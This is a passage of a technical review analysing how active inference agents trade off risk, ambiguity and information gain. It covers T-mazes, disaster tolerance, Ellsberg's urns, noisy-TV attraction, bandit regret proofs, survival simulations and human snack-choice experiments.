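They use the state form, with log-preferences of +1000 for standing where the money is, −1000 for standing where the loss is, and 0 everywhere else. (The caption of their maze figure swaps the two signs.) To turn these numbers into probabilities, we exponentiate them and divide by their sum over the eight states. The logarithm of that sum is 1000.693. The risk of a first move is this constant, minus the average log-preference of the states the agent may end up in, minus the entropy of the distribution over those states.

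| First move | Log-preferences of the two possible states | Average | Entropy | Risk | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the middle | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 1000 | 0 |
| Go to the cue | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 1000 | 0 |
| Enter a top arm | +1000 and −1000 | 0 | 0.693 | 1000 | 0 |

Every first move has the same score. The gamble averages to 0, the same as the cue, and the entropy is the same everywhere because the agent does not yet know where the money is. Ambiguity does not break the tie either, because it is zero everywhere in this maze.

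Looking two moves ahead does not help. The algorithm of Da Costa and colleagues scores fixed sequences of actions, and all sixteen sequences also tie. Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, point out that this scoring ignores later choices that depend on what the agent sees. In their example, an obstacle blocks either the left or the right passage on a short route. "Enter, then go left" and "enter, then go right" may both score badly, even though entering and then taking the open passage would be fine.

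Some active inference agents plan in this conditional way, using a method from *Sophisticated Inference* (2020). In the T-maze, such an agent scores 1,000.69 nats over the two steps if it starts with the cue, 1,000.69 if it starts with a top arm, and 2,000 if it stays in the middle. Lower is better, so it leaves the middle. The cue and the arm tie because the agent can walk out of a losing arm, so it learns as much from the arm as from the cue and collects $1,000 on average either way.

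So the agent needs some further reason to choose the cue. In the version by Sajid and colleagues, the agent cannot leave a top arm once it has entered. With the dollar amounts above, an agent that plans conditionally then prefers the cue by 1,000 nats, but an agent with no aversion to risk also prefers the cue. Kuhn shows this for a plain reward maximiser, which values the gamble at 0 and going to the cue first at 1. The reward maximiser that Sajid and colleagues simulated went to the cue only about half the time. They attribute this to its indifference to information, an explanation Kuhn calls reductive.

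Noise in the arms would also break the tie. Sajid and colleagues let each arm give its proper outcome only 98% of the time, which adds 0.098 nats of ambiguity to each. If the arms in the maze of Da Costa and colleagues had this noise, the cue would score better by 0.098 nats, and an agent choosing in proportion to exp(−G) would prefer it to a given arm 52% of the time. The margin would be the same for stakes of one dollar or a million, so it does not come from fear of loss. If the cue were wrong one time in twenty, its ambiguity would be 0.199 nats, and the agent would try an arm first. *Realising Synthetic Active Inference Agents, Part II* (2023) also has a maze with unreliable arms, and at its starting position the agent receives one of the two cue signals at random. This gives staying put a real ambiguity of 0.693 nats, the kind of penalty that Da Costa and colleagues ascribe to the middle,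 but it does not favour the cue over the arms or the arms over the cue.

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, get the agent to the cue in another way. Their arms are traps, and the agent plans only one step ahead. Both arms lead to a single hidden state where cheese and a shock are equally likely, so entering an arm yields no information, while the cue yields one bit. Using a single state is hard to justify, because whatever the agent first finds in an arm is all it will ever find there. Separate states for "trapped with cheese" and "trapped with shocks" would fit the maze better, and an arm would then also yield one bit. If the agent's preferences for cheese and against shocks were equally strong, the cue and the trap would score equally.

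The designer can also make the loss a little larger than the prize. Changing the loss from −1000 to −1001 makes the cue beat the arm by half a nat, and changing it to −1005 makes the cue win by 2.5 nats. Da Costa and colleagues reject this adjustment for a reward maximiser because, in complex environments, changing the numbers can change behaviour in unexpected ways. They want the caution to come from the objective instead. But with the true rewards, their agent is as undecided between the cue and the arm as the reward maximiser, so it needs the same adjustment.

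Kuhn accepts the reported behaviour in the maze and disputes only the conclusion drawn from it, since an agent whose utility function flattens as winnings grow also goes to the cue. Another example from Kuhn's paper is stronger evidence against the claim. A paraglider can climb a mountain 1 km high, with a 40% chance of ending in a chasm, or one 1.5 km high, with a 60% chance of the same. The reward is the height, so both climbs have an expected reward of 0.6. If utility is the square root of height, the safer mountain has the higher expected utility, 0.60 against 0.49. The active inference agent is indifferent because the two climbs also have the same entropy, 0.673 nats.

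Suppose there were also an easy path to a ledge at 0.6 km. Its outcome is certain, so it has no entropy, and its G is 0.673 nats worse than that of either climb. The agent would therefore choose to climb and risk the chasm.

### The price of a disaster

An agent can press a button to learn the answer to a yes-or-no question. It considers both answers equally likely, so pressing the button yields one bit of information, or 0.693 nats. The press also causes a disaster with probability p, purely by chance. The agent can instead do nothing, which is neutral. Suppose the designer sets the log preference for the disaster 20 nats below neutral, which makes the disaster about 485 million times less probable than the neutral outcome under the preferences.

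In the outcome form, the agent compares an expected loss of 20p with an information gain of 0.693, so it presses the button whenever p is below 3.5%. If it pressed the button twenty times at that limit, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 50%. An agent that maximised the same expected log-preferences without the information term would press the button only if the answer helped it get something it wanted.

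The tolerated probability is 0.693 divided by the size of the penalty. The table gives this probability for three penalties from the literature, the example above and one extreme case.

| Penalty below neutral, in nats | Where it comes from | Highest chance of disaster the agent accepts for one bit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | *Sophisticated Inference*, T-maze | 35% |
| 6 | Sajid and colleagues, T-maze | 12% |
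| 20 | The example above | 3.5% |
| 1,000 | Da Costa and colleagues, T-maze | 1 in 1,443 |
| 693,147 | Needed for the target in the last column | 1 in a million |

A penalty of 693,147 nats corresponds to a preference probability of one in 10 to the power 301,030. This is too small for ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, whose smallest positive value is about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴, with a natural logarithm of about −744. An agent that stored its preferences as plain probabilities therefore could not have a tolerance below 1 in 1,074 without setting the probability to zero. Storing the logarithms instead removes this limit. The designer would still have to guess how much information might become available, since the tolerance grows with it. If the button settled twenty independent questions, the agent with the 20-nat penalty would accept a 69% chance of disaster.

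The disaster itself can be informative. Suppose a hidden fault causes it, and the agent learns from the result whether the fault was there. The agent's uncertainty about the fault then adds to the bonus, and the tolerance rises from 3.5% to about 4.4%.

Wilson and colleagues suggest counting information only when it concerns observations the agent has preferences about. This would remove the worst of these trades, because the agent would have no reason to risk anything for an answer unrelated to its goals. But by their own account, it would still explore things it wants to avoid, which would include a disaster.

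### Ellsberg's urns

The standard example of ambiguity in economics comes from Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds fifty red balls and fifty black ones, another holds a hundred red and black balls in an unknown mix, and a person who draws red from the urn of their choice wins a prize. As Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) describe in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, people usually choose the known urn, and still choose it when the winning colour changes to black. No single belief about the unknown urn can explain both choices, because someone who avoids it on the suspicion that it is short of red balls should want it when black wins.

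If an active inference agent starts out believing that every share of red balls in the unknown urn, from none to all, is equally likely, its chance of winning is one half with either urn. A draw from either urn has an entropy of 0.693 nats. For the known urn, all of this entropy is due to chance. For the unknown urn, the entropy would average 0.5 nats if the agent knew the mix, so the remaining 0.193 nats are information about the mix. In the outcome form, the agent therefore prefers the unknown urn by 0.193 nats, and picks it 55% of the time if it samples in proportion to exp(−G).

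The bonus is the same when black wins. As with the human choices, no single belief can explain this agent's choices by expected utility, but the agent prefers the unknown urn, while the human choices favor the known one. With preferences of 0.9 for winning and 0.1 for losing, it would take the unknown urn even if the known one held 58 red balls. Sharper preferences reduce the effect, and so does experience. If the agent puts each ball back after drawing it, the information in the next draw falls to 0.137 nats after one draw and to roughly 0.005 after a hundred.

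Grau-Moya and colleagues note that an ordinary Bayesian reward maximiser is neutral about ambiguity. They describe a rule that makes an agent averse to ambiguity by keeping several beliefs about the unknown urn and valuing the urn by the worst of them. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (2012) also explains Ellsberg's result by mixing in some worst-case reasoning. If the active inference agent valued the unknown urn as though it held only 40 red balls, its expected log-preference would drop by 0.22 nats with the 0.9 and 0.1 preferences, enough to outweigh the bonus. But this rule would be an addition to G.

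### A coin that stays interesting

The bonus for the urn fades because the agent can learn only so much about a fixed mix of balls. A screen that shows heads or tails at random once a second gives the agent nothing to learn beyond the odds. Whether the screen carries a bonus depends on how the agent models it.

If the model has a single state, "in front of the screen", and treats the picture as random output from that state, the information gain is zero. If the model treats the face of the coin as part of the hidden state and the agent sees it exactly, each new flip resolves 0.693 nats of uncertainty. Earlier flips do not help to predict the next one, so the bonus is the same on the thousandth visit as on the first. With this model, an agent that plans thirty steps ahead would gain 20.8 nats by watching the screen, and would give up a prize worth 20 nats to do it. In the state form the difference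 between the two models is twice as large, because each visit raises expected free energy by 0.693 nats under the first model and lowers it by 0.693 under the second.

A bigger screen is more attractive. If it had 100 by 100 pixels, each black or white at random, every frame would be worth 6,931 nats, nearly seven times the difference in value between getting the money and getting nothing in the T-maze of Da Costa and colleagues.

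Reinforcement learning researchers call this the "noisy TV" problem. An agent rewarded for encountering things it cannot predict may stay in front of a television showing static and stop exploring. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) attribute this to confusing uncertainty that more data would reduce with uncertainty that no amount of data can reduce. They distinguish a television that is already on from one that the agent switches on with a remote control. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the problem to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991, and Hou and colleagues still called it open in 2025. Their method rewards the agent for improving its predictions, so the reward stops once the agent has learned the odds of a coin and its predictions no longer improve.

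Active inference has a partial answer. Noise cancels out of the outcome form of expected free energy and counts against a plan in the state form. The agent in *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (2026) behaves accordingly. It took a longer route to its goal to avoid a room where observations were much noisier than elsewhere, and it went back to the short route when the noise was reduced. But there the noise was in the sensor model. An agent whose model treats the same randomness as part of the state of the world is drawn to it, and if a neural network has learned the model from data, no designer has decided how the model treats that randomness.

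This can be a safety problem when the random thing is also dangerous. A delivery robot at the kerb of a busy road keeps gaining information if it sees each passing car clearly but cannot predict when the next will come. Its preferences have to be strong enough to outweigh that information gain at every moment.

*What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) shows that the standard agent counts novelty twice when observations determine the state, as they do for the clearly seen coin. The information about the state already includes what the flip reveals about the odds, and the agent adds that part again as novelty. For a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, the first flip is worth 0.693 + 0.193 = 0.886 nats. If the coin turns out to be fair, the extra 0.193 fades as the agent learns, and the 0.693 remains.

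### The room with no way out

An agent is choosing between two rooms that are equally good places to be. In the first, the sensor readings never change, but the agent cannot leave. It can leave the second at any time, but a flickering lamp there switches the sensor at random between two readings. The agent plans five steps ahead and compares staying in each room for all five.

In the state form, the open room adds 0.693 nats of ambiguity to G at each step and the closed room adds none. Over five steps, G is 3.47 nats lower for the closed room, so an agent that samples in proportion to exp(−G) enters it 32 times out of 33. With ten steps the gap would be 6.93 nats, so planning further ahead makes the agent more likely to lock itself in.

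In the outcome form, the agent is indifferent if the designer gives the three readings equal preference. If the designer instead gives the two rooms equal preference and derives the preferences over readings from that, each flicker reading gets half the probability of the quiet one, and the 3.47 nats return. Neither version penalizes the loss of the exit.

One measure that would capture it is *empowerment*, the amount of information an agent's actions can transmit to what it observes next. Wilson and colleagues compute it for their T-maze. The agent has one bit at the start, 1.585 bits after it has seen the cue, and zero in a trap, where every action leads to the same observation. They argue that an agent which minimises free energy will gain empowerment as it explores, so engineers don't need to add empowerment as an objective. The two-room example contradicts this for the state form. In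 the open room, the agent can stay or walk into the quiet room, and it can tell from the readings which it has done, so it has one bit of empowerment, which it gives up to escape a flickering lamp.

*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) makes a more general case for the view of Wilson and colleagues. It argues that active inference agents maximise the entropy of their future states, as long as they can control those states, and so seek positions from which they can reach many others. But G scores one plan at a time, and it includes only the entropy of the forecast under that plan. A plan to stay in the open room has a single predictable state at every step, and its score does not include the other places the agent could have gone.

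An exit does have value to an agent that plans conditionally and expects something better to turn up outside. If there were a one-in-ten chance of this within the five steps, the better thing would have to be worth about 35 nats to keep the agent out of the closed room. The maze that Nuijten and de Vries built for their experiments offers a similar choice. It has a "safe sink", which gives a reward of 0.33 and which the agent can never leave, while an agent that finds out where the goal is and reacts to where it lands can get a reward of 1. Agents that both sought information and planned conditionally passed up the sink and reached the goal. They did so for the larger reward. If the goal's reward had been below 0.33, no term in G would have penalized the sink for being permanent. Some reinforcement-learning methods do measure whether an agent can undo what it has done.

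## Simulated agents and proofs about learning

An agent makes mistakes while it learns about its surroundings by acting in them. Researchers have counted the mistakes of active inference agents in simulations and, more recently, proved how fast some of these mistakes accumulate.

### A frozen lake with one hole

FrozenLake is a reinforcement learning test environment from OpenAI Gym. An agent crosses a grid of ice to fetch a Frisbee, and falling into a hole ends the attempt. In *Active inference: demystified and compared*, Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2021) use a version with nine squares. The agent starts in a corner. Of two squares that are each three moves away, one has the Frisbee and the other has the hole, and nothing on the ice shows which is which. An attempt lasts at most fifteen moves and scores 100 if the agent reaches the Frisbee and 0 if it doesn't.

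The active inference agent's preferences put the Frisbee 4 nats above a neutral outcome and the hole 4 nats below, so the Frisbee is about 3,000 times as probable as the hole under those preferences. A second active inference agent had no preferences. Two of the three reinforcement learners used Q-learning, which learns a value for each action in each place by trial and error. One took a random action 10% of the time, and the other began by acting entirely at random and gradually stopped doing so. The third was a Bayesian agent that keeps beliefs about where its actions lead and where the reward is.

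Each agent made 500 attempts in each of 200 runs. The Frisbee stayed put in one version of the lake, and in the other it swapped places with the hole at attempts 21, 121, 141, 251 and 451. The table gives the average scores and the number of failed attempts per run that each implies.

| Agent | Fixed lake: score | Failures in 500 | Swapping lake: score | Failures in 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, 10% random | 97.79 | 11 | 66.08 | 170 |
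| Q-learning, randomness fading | 80.44 | 98 | 65.13 | 174 |
| Bayesian reinforcement learning | 99.76 | 1.2 | 64.39 | 178 |
| Active inference | 99.88 | 0.6 | 98.90 | 5.5 |
| Active inference, no preferences | 50.03 | 250 | 50.22 | 249 |

A failure can be a fall or an attempt that ran out of moves, and the scores do not separate the two. For the active inference agent, though, the expected number of falls accounts for nearly every failure. It has to guess on the first attempt, so it falls in half of the runs. If it never fell again in the fixed lake, its average score would be 99.90. In the swapping lake, each swap should send it into the hole once, because it walks to where the Frisbee used to be. Including the first attempt, that makes an average of 5.5 falls per run and a score of 98.90, which is the reported score.

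So the agent learned from a single fall, but it did nothing to avoid that fall. With preferences of +4 and −4, a blind guess averages out to neutral, and the answer is worth 0.693 nats of information, so the agent steps onto one of the squares. (Its preferences also discouraged it from remaining at the start.)

The agent recovered quickly after each swap mainly because its model included a variable for which of the two possible maps was in force, so one fall was enough to identify the current map. The reinforcement learners had no such variable and took about 40 attempts to relearn the lake after the first swap. Sajid, Ball and colleagues accept that a Bayesian learner with a richer model might recover as well. When they gave the agents matching rewards and preferences in the fixed lake, Bayesian reinforcement learning and active inference behaved almost identically.

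In one of those matched settings, the hole carried a penalty and the Frisbee had no value. All three kinds of agent kept away from both squares, used up their fifteen moves and scored zero. Their caution came from the penalty. The paper equates the penalty of −100 with a log-preference of −log 5, or −1.61 nats. An even chance of the hole therefore carries an expected penalty of 0.80 nats for the first step, slightly more than the 0.693 nats of information the agent would gain, and every further step in the hole adds to it. If the hole had trapped the agent for only one step, a penalty below 1.39 nats would have been too weak to keep it out.

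The agent without preferences reached the hole about as often as the Frisbee. Sajid, Ball and colleagues call this sensible for an agent that seeks only information, since finding the hole also reveals where the Frisbee is. They then let agents learn their preferences from experience. Some fell in early, kept falling in, and came to prefer holes. When agents learned their preferences and their sensor model together, they went straight to the hole after five attempts. Sajid, Ball and colleagues count this as success because the agent has settled into a consistent way of behaving. It is a bad result for a claim about caution, because the agents learned to prefer the danger.

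### Bandits and regret

A *multi-armed bandit* is a choice between several options, or arms, each of which pays out with its own unknown probability. The agent sees only the result of the arm it plays. Statisticians first studied the problem to improve medical trials, where each arm is a treatment and each round is a patient.

The usual score is *regret*, the average number of wins an agent gives up compared with always playing the best arm. Suppose nine arms win half the time and a tenth wins 60% of the time. An agent that picks arms at random gives up 90,000 wins in a million rounds. Its regret is *linear*, since it doubles when the number of rounds doubles. With the best algorithms, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, which here comes to about 620 wins in a million rounds.

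*An empirical evaluation of active inference in multi-armed bandits* (Marković, Stojić and colleagues, 2021) tested active inference on problems with 10 to 80 arms, where the best arm won 5, 10 or 20 percentage points more often than the rest. It compared active inference with two strong algorithms, Bayesian upper confidence bound, which ranks arms by an optimistic estimate of each, and optimistic Thompson sampling, which ranks them by a random draw from its beliefs, biased upwards. All the agents updated their beliefs with the same rule, so they differed only in how they chose arms.

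Active inference was inefficient in the long run when the best arm stayed the same, but it did substantially better than both rivals when the best arm changed at random. In the changing problems, the chance of a change was between 0.5% and 4% per round, so an arm stayed best for 25 to 200 rounds on average, and an agent that spent many rounds double-checking would have had little time left to use what it had learned. One explanation for both results is that active inference settles on an arm quickly. Settling on the wrong arm does limited damage if the best arm will soon change, but it lowers the expected reward in every later round if the best arm never changes.

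### How a greedy agent gives up on the best action

A proof from October 2026 shows how this can happen. In *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, Melih Kandemir and Mustafa Mert Çelikok compare how fast novelty fades with how fast an agent's estimates become reliable.

In a small example of the problem, an agent chooses between two buttons. One wins 45% of the time, and the agent knows this. The other wins 50% of the time, but the agent initially believes that every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The agent's preferences put a win one nat above a loss, so a button's score is its estimated chance of winning plus its novelty. The agent is *greedy*, meaning it always presses the button with the higher score.

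The new button starts with an estimate of 0.5 and a novelty of 0.193, for a total of 0.693, compared with 0.45 for the familiar button. After one loss the estimate falls to 0.333 and the novelty to 0.137. The total is 0.470, so the agent tries again. After a second loss the estimate is 0.25 and the novelty 0.104, for a total of 0.354. The agent goes back to the familiar button and never presses the new one again, so it never corrects its estimate. This happens in one run out of four, and in those runs the agent wins 500 fewer times in every 10,000 rounds. If a win were worth four nats more than a loss instead of one, the novelty would count for a quarter as much, and a single loss would be enough to send the agent back to the familiar button.

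The cause is that novelty shrinks faster than the error in the agent's estimate. For an option with two outcomes that the agent has tried N times, novelty is roughly 1/(2N), while the typical error is about 0.5/√N if the true odds are even.

| Number of tries | Typical error of the estimate | Novelty, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.00005 |

A greedy learner can abandon a good option too early unless its exploration bonus is about as large as the error that bad luck can cause in its estimates. Kandemir and Çelikok call a bonus *valid* if, with high probability, it is at least as large as the amount by which the agent underestimates an action. They prove that after any fixed number of visits N, there is at least a 1 in 64 chance of an underestimate of order 1/√N, provided that the action's results vary enough. Novelty shrinks as 1/N, so it eventually drops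 below any valid bonus. Multiplying novelty by a constant only postpones this, and a weight ten times larger allows about a hundred times as many tries before it happens.

Their theorem uses a problem in which this does permanent damage. A risky action yields a payoff of 1 or 0 with equal probability, and a safe action yields slightly less than one half, so the risky action is better on average. With probability at least 1/24, the agent has a run of bad luck, switches to the safe action and never tries the risky one again, so its expected regret grows linearly with the number of rounds.

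The theorem shows that for each fixed weight on novelty, the agent fails on some problem, but not that it fails on every problem. The damage can also be small. With a weight of 1 and the lightest prior the theorem allows, the agent plays the risky action at most 800 times in an unlucky run. The safe action is worse by only 1/320 per round, but this loss matters because it never stops.

The proof covers greedy agents that explore by novelty alone and already know the rewards. Kandemir and Çelikok do not prove the same for a greedy agent that also seeks information about states. They use a separate argument for the more usual agent, which chooses in proportion to exp(−G). If its preferences stay fixed, every action keeps some minimum probability, however much the agent has learned. With two actions, two steps per attempt, one nat per unit of reward and the prior they use, that minimum is about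 0.9%. Such an agent never gives up the better action for good, but it also keeps taking the worse one, even if that means a fall, at least once in about 110 attempts on average, so its regret is linear too.

### What a square root buys

Novelty shrinks as the square of the error, so its square root shrinks in proportion to the error. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, implies that if two distributions differ by a divergence of D nats, the averages they give for any bounded quantity differ by at most √(D/2) times the range of that quantity. After a hundred tries of the even-odds option, novelty is 0.005 nats, so √(D/2) is √0.0025 = 0.05, which is the typical error of the estimate.

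Kandemir and Çelikok's corrected agent, "calibrated" active inference, adds to the value of each action the bonus

2 × (range of future value) × √(ℓ × novelty),

plus a smaller term that fades faster. Here ℓ is a factor that grows slowly, with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The agent acts greedily and ignores information about states. In the example with two buttons, the square root alone, without the other factors, would be 0.322 after two losses. Added to the estimate of 0.25, it gives 0.572, so the agent tries the new button again.

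The regret of this agent grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, so four times as many rounds lead to about twice the regret. This requires raising novelty to the power one half. The agent can still lock itself out of the best option if the power is higher, and it explores too much if the power is lower. At a power of one quarter, its regret can grow as the number of rounds to the power three quarters.

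If the reward stays the same, the correction gives active inference no advantage over ordinary methods. The guarantee for Bayes-UCBVI, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that bases its exploration bonus on its uncertainty about value, is better by a factor of the square root of the number of states an action can lead to. This is because the active inference agent explores partly to learn things about the world that don't affect the reward.

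The correction helps when goals depend on the agent's own data. Suppose somebody finds a place in the agent's records that it has reached less often than chance would predict, and then offers a reward for going there. Bayes-UCBVI's bonus is accurate for any goal fixed in advance, but it can be too small for a goal picked in this way, and the algorithm can then permanently stop choosing the right action. Novelty does not depend on the goal, so its square root covers every goal at once, as does an older kind of bonus based on visit counts. In the worst case, this protection multiplies regret by the square root of the number of states, or 10 for a world with 100 states. The researchers think agents whose set points adapt to their own history would benefit. The agents that sought out holes on the frozen lake also got their preferences from experience, but a better bonus would only have helped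 them pursue those preferences.

The correction adds value to actions that the agent has seldom tried, and it does so for longer than uncorrected novelty would. It is therefore not a form of caution. It makes a button with unknown consequences more attractive, whether the consequence is a missed prize or an injury.

### A random branch in a known world

Novelty concerns the agent's model, but the standard agent's G also includes information gain about states. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that this part of G can mislead an agent that has nothing left to learn. The agent knows the true probabilities and rewards and can see which state it is in. One branch leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step. The other moves the agent to a random state at each step and gives less reward.

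To check the proof with numbers, suppose the random branch has 100 possible states and gives no reward, an attempt lasts ten steps, and each unit of reward is worth one nat. The steady branch gives nine units of reward, worth 9 nats. On the random branch, each new state resolves log 100, or 4.6 nats, of uncertainty, which adds up to 46 nats over the ten steps. The agent therefore takes the random branch on every attempt and earns nothing, just as it would keep watching a screen of random pixels.

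The effect depends on how many nats a unit of reward is worth. In this example the agent returns to the steady branch once that value exceeds about 5.1. But sharper preferences also reduce the weight of novelty. In the button example, raising the stakes from one nat to four made the agent give up after one loss instead of two. A designer therefore has to sharpen the preferences to make the agent ignore useless randomness, but soften them to keep it testing promising actions. The calibrated agent avoids this conflict by leaving information about states out of its objective. That objective differs from G, so the guarantee does not carry over to the standard agent.

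### Harm that regret does not count

Regret measures lost reward, so it doesn't distinguish harmless failures from harmful ones. On the frozen lake, an agent that wanders until it runs out of moves scores zero, the same as one that falls through the ice.

Low regret can even require harm. In the bandit with a million rounds, an algorithm with the best possible long-run regret must play each of the nine inferior arms about 690 times, because it takes that much evidence to tell 50% from 60% reliably. An arm that never wins is much easier to recognise, but the same bound still requires about 15 plays of it. If the arms are treatments and a loss is a death, a statistically efficient algorithm would give a worthless drug to about 15 patients. Constrained reinforcement learning deals with this by counting harm separately from reward.

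An agent that locks itself out does not avoid harm either, although its behaviour can look careful. A greedy agent tends to keep trying an option it overrates and so correct its mistake, but it may drop an option it underrates and never learn its true value. Over time this pushes it towards familiar actions, which prolongs the harm if the familiar action is the harmful one. Familiarity also does not protect against rare disasters. If a button causes a disaster once in a thousand presses, there is a 61% chance that the agent will see none in its first 500, and by then the button is no longer novel enough to prompt further checks.

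### Staying alive between two food sources

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, measure survival directly in a simulation. They put agents on a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners. An agent can store up to 30 units of energy, loses one at every step, and dies at zero. Food restores 15 units, but it appears and disappears at random, and an agent can tell whether a source has food only by standing on it.

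They compared active inference with the *maximum occupancy principle*, under which an agent tries to maximize the variety of its future actions and states. The agent has no goals and no preference for staying alive, but it avoids death because a dead agent has only one action left, so its future has no variety. In these simulations, only the variety of actions counted. The active inference agent preferred all combinations of place and energy equally, except for a strong preference against zero energy.

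The active inference agent's behavior depended on its *inverse temperature*, a number that sets how strictly it follows the scores. At 0.5, its actions were quite random, and it roamed over most of the grid and survived for 539 steps on average. At 10, it almost always took the best-scoring action and survived for 4,883 steps, 99.8% of which it spent standing at a single food source.

The ambiguity term helps to explain why the agent stayed there. The agent can tell whether a source has food when standing on it, but its readings anywhere else are pure noise. Each step spent elsewhere therefore adds 0.693 nats of ambiguity. In this grid, the clearest readings happen to be where the food is, so reducing ambiguity also helps the agent survive.

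The maximum occupancy agent adjusted its behaviour to its energy without tuning. It wandered when its energy was above about 15 units and headed for food when it was lower. The active inference agent also became less random as it grew hungry, but the inverse temperature set its overall level of randomness. At an inverse temperature of 0.8, the two agents lived about equally long and were about equally random in their choices, but the maximum occupancy agent moved around the grid more. It travelled between the sources 13.3 times per thousand steps, compared with 3.8 for the active inference agent, and spent 26% of its time standing on a source, compared with 41%.

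An agent that values its future choices has a reason to avoid irreversible mistakes, and G provides no such reason. Offered the open room and the closed one, the agent would count the loss of the exit against the closed one. But it considers only its own options, so it would have no reason to avoid an action that injured a bystander and left those options intact. The active inference agent also outlived it by giving up exploration.

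Mylonas and Moreno-Bote also had to decide how much dying should add to expected free energy. Their preferences gave a state of zero energy a probability of one in a million, which adds 13.8 nats for every step spent dead, or about 1,382 in total once the agent discounts the future by 1% per step. With that penalty, the agent became strongly risk-averse and kept to a small part of the grid. With no penalty, all but the more decisive agents rated being nearly dead above being well fed, because each further step alive adds to expected free energy and death stops the total from growing. For the main experiments, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote chose a penalty of 100 because the agent then both survived and explored. This corresponds to a preference probability of about 0.37 for the dead state.

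## Experiments on human choice

Active inference began as an account of living things, so it makes sense to check whether people show the caution or curiosity in its formula. Most people avoid Ellsberg's unknown urn, which is evidence against a close match, because an agent that minimises the outcome form of expected free energy prefers that urn. Ellsberg was not testing this theory, but psychologists have since designed choices for which active inference and ordinary utility theory make different predictions, and have fitted both to people's decisions.

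### Snacks for hungry students

Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior*, recruited 20 students at the University of Salzburg and asked them not to eat for at least three and a half hours. Each student rated 18 snacks, and the experimenters kept the six in the middle of that student's ranking. In each of 300 trials, the student chose between two lotteries, each listing one to four different snacks that were equally likely to come up. At the end, the experimenters picked one trial at random and played the chosen lottery for real food.

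In half the trials, the two snack lotteries had nearly the same expected utility but listed different numbers of snacks. A utility maximiser has no reason to prefer either of two lotteries with equal expected utility, but their risk differs if their entropies differ. A lottery with one snack has an entropy of zero, and a lottery with four equally likely snacks has an entropy of log 4, so risk is 1.386 nats lower for the four-snack lottery. An agent that chose in proportion to exp(−risk) would therefore take the four-snack lottery four times in five.

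Entropy here reflects only how many different outcomes are possible. Schwartenbeck and colleagues separately measured how much those outcomes differ in appeal, using the variance of the utilities. A person could like one kind of spread and dislike the other, so the experimenters ran a regression for each student with expected utility, variance and entropy as possible influences on choice. The table counts the students for whom each influence was statistically significant.

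| Influence | Attracted the student | Put the student off | No clear effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 19 | 0 | 1 |
| Variance in appeal | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Entropy (length of the list) | 14 | 3 | 3 |

Most students preferred the less predictable lottery. The group was split on variance, which is closer to what economists call risk. Six liked longer lists but disliked variance, so whether they count as cautious depends on whether caution means avoiding unpredictability or avoiding variance.

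In a second analysis, Schwartenbeck and colleagues compared two versions of a model that differed only in whether they included the entropy. They fitted each version to each student's choices by adjusting the student's preferences for the snacks and a precision parameter, which plays the same role as the inverse temperature in Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's simulations. The version with entropy did better for 15 of the 20 students, though for two of these the difference was negligible, and a single student accounted for about two thirds of the total advantage. The group comparison, which gives little weight to such outliers, still strongly favoured the version with entropy. But when the experimenters gave every student the same precision, that version was ahead for only 12 students and the summed scores were almost equal.

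They also picked out the trials on which the two versions' predictions differed most, where the version with entropy gave one lottery a probability of at least 70% and the version without it gave that lottery at most 55%. Students chose that lottery in 75% of these trials.

These results support the risk term more than G as a whole. If the model treated the snack as a purely random outcome, G would reduce to expected log-preference, and the agent would be indifferent to the length of the list, like the utility maximiser that did worse in the comparison. Schwartenbeck and colleagues instead treat the snack as a state the student ends up in and use only the divergence from the preferred states, so the entropy counts in full.

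They describe the students' behaviour as keeping their options open, which fits only loosely because a student who takes the four-snack lottery has no say in which snack comes up. They also distinguish the entropy from ordinary curiosity, since its purpose is not to reduce uncertainty. However, *Cooperation and Social Rules Emerging From the Principle of Surprise Minimization*, a later article in the same tradition, calls the entropy an "exploration bonus" and presents the theory as an extension of utility maximisation.

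The students may also have preferred the side of the screen with more items. A control experiment without food did not rule this out. Nineteen people from the same pool chose between options with one to four colours each, and after each choice a square in one of the chosen option's colours appeared for four seconds. They could not win anything, and the experimenters used only colours that the participants neither strongly liked nor disliked. The participants again favoured options with more colours, even after the analysis allowed for a liking for particular colours. Payoffs can hardly explain this, but options with more colours also had more items on display. A choice between one colour shown four times and four different colours would have separated a preference for more colours from a preference for more items.

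Surprise could also have the opposite effect. *Surprise Acts as a Reducer of Outcome Value in Human Reinforcement Learning* (Sumiya and Katahira, 2020) proposes a model in which surprise reduces an outcome's value, so people become more risk-averse when outcomes often surprise them. The snack experiment provides little evidence about that kind of caution, because every prize was something the student moderately liked. The entropy term gives the same value to adding a fourth chocolate bar to a list of three as to adding an electric shock, and only the preferences distinguish the two.

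### Apples and a ranger

Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making*, used a task closer to the maze with the cue. Over 120 trials, twenty-five people chose between two paths to collect apples, which they could exchange for money. The safe path always gave six apples. The risky path gave between 0 and 12, averaging 9.6 in a good context and 2.4 in a bad one, and the context changed at random from trial to trial. Before choosing, participants could pay a ranger one apple to learn the context, except on some trials.

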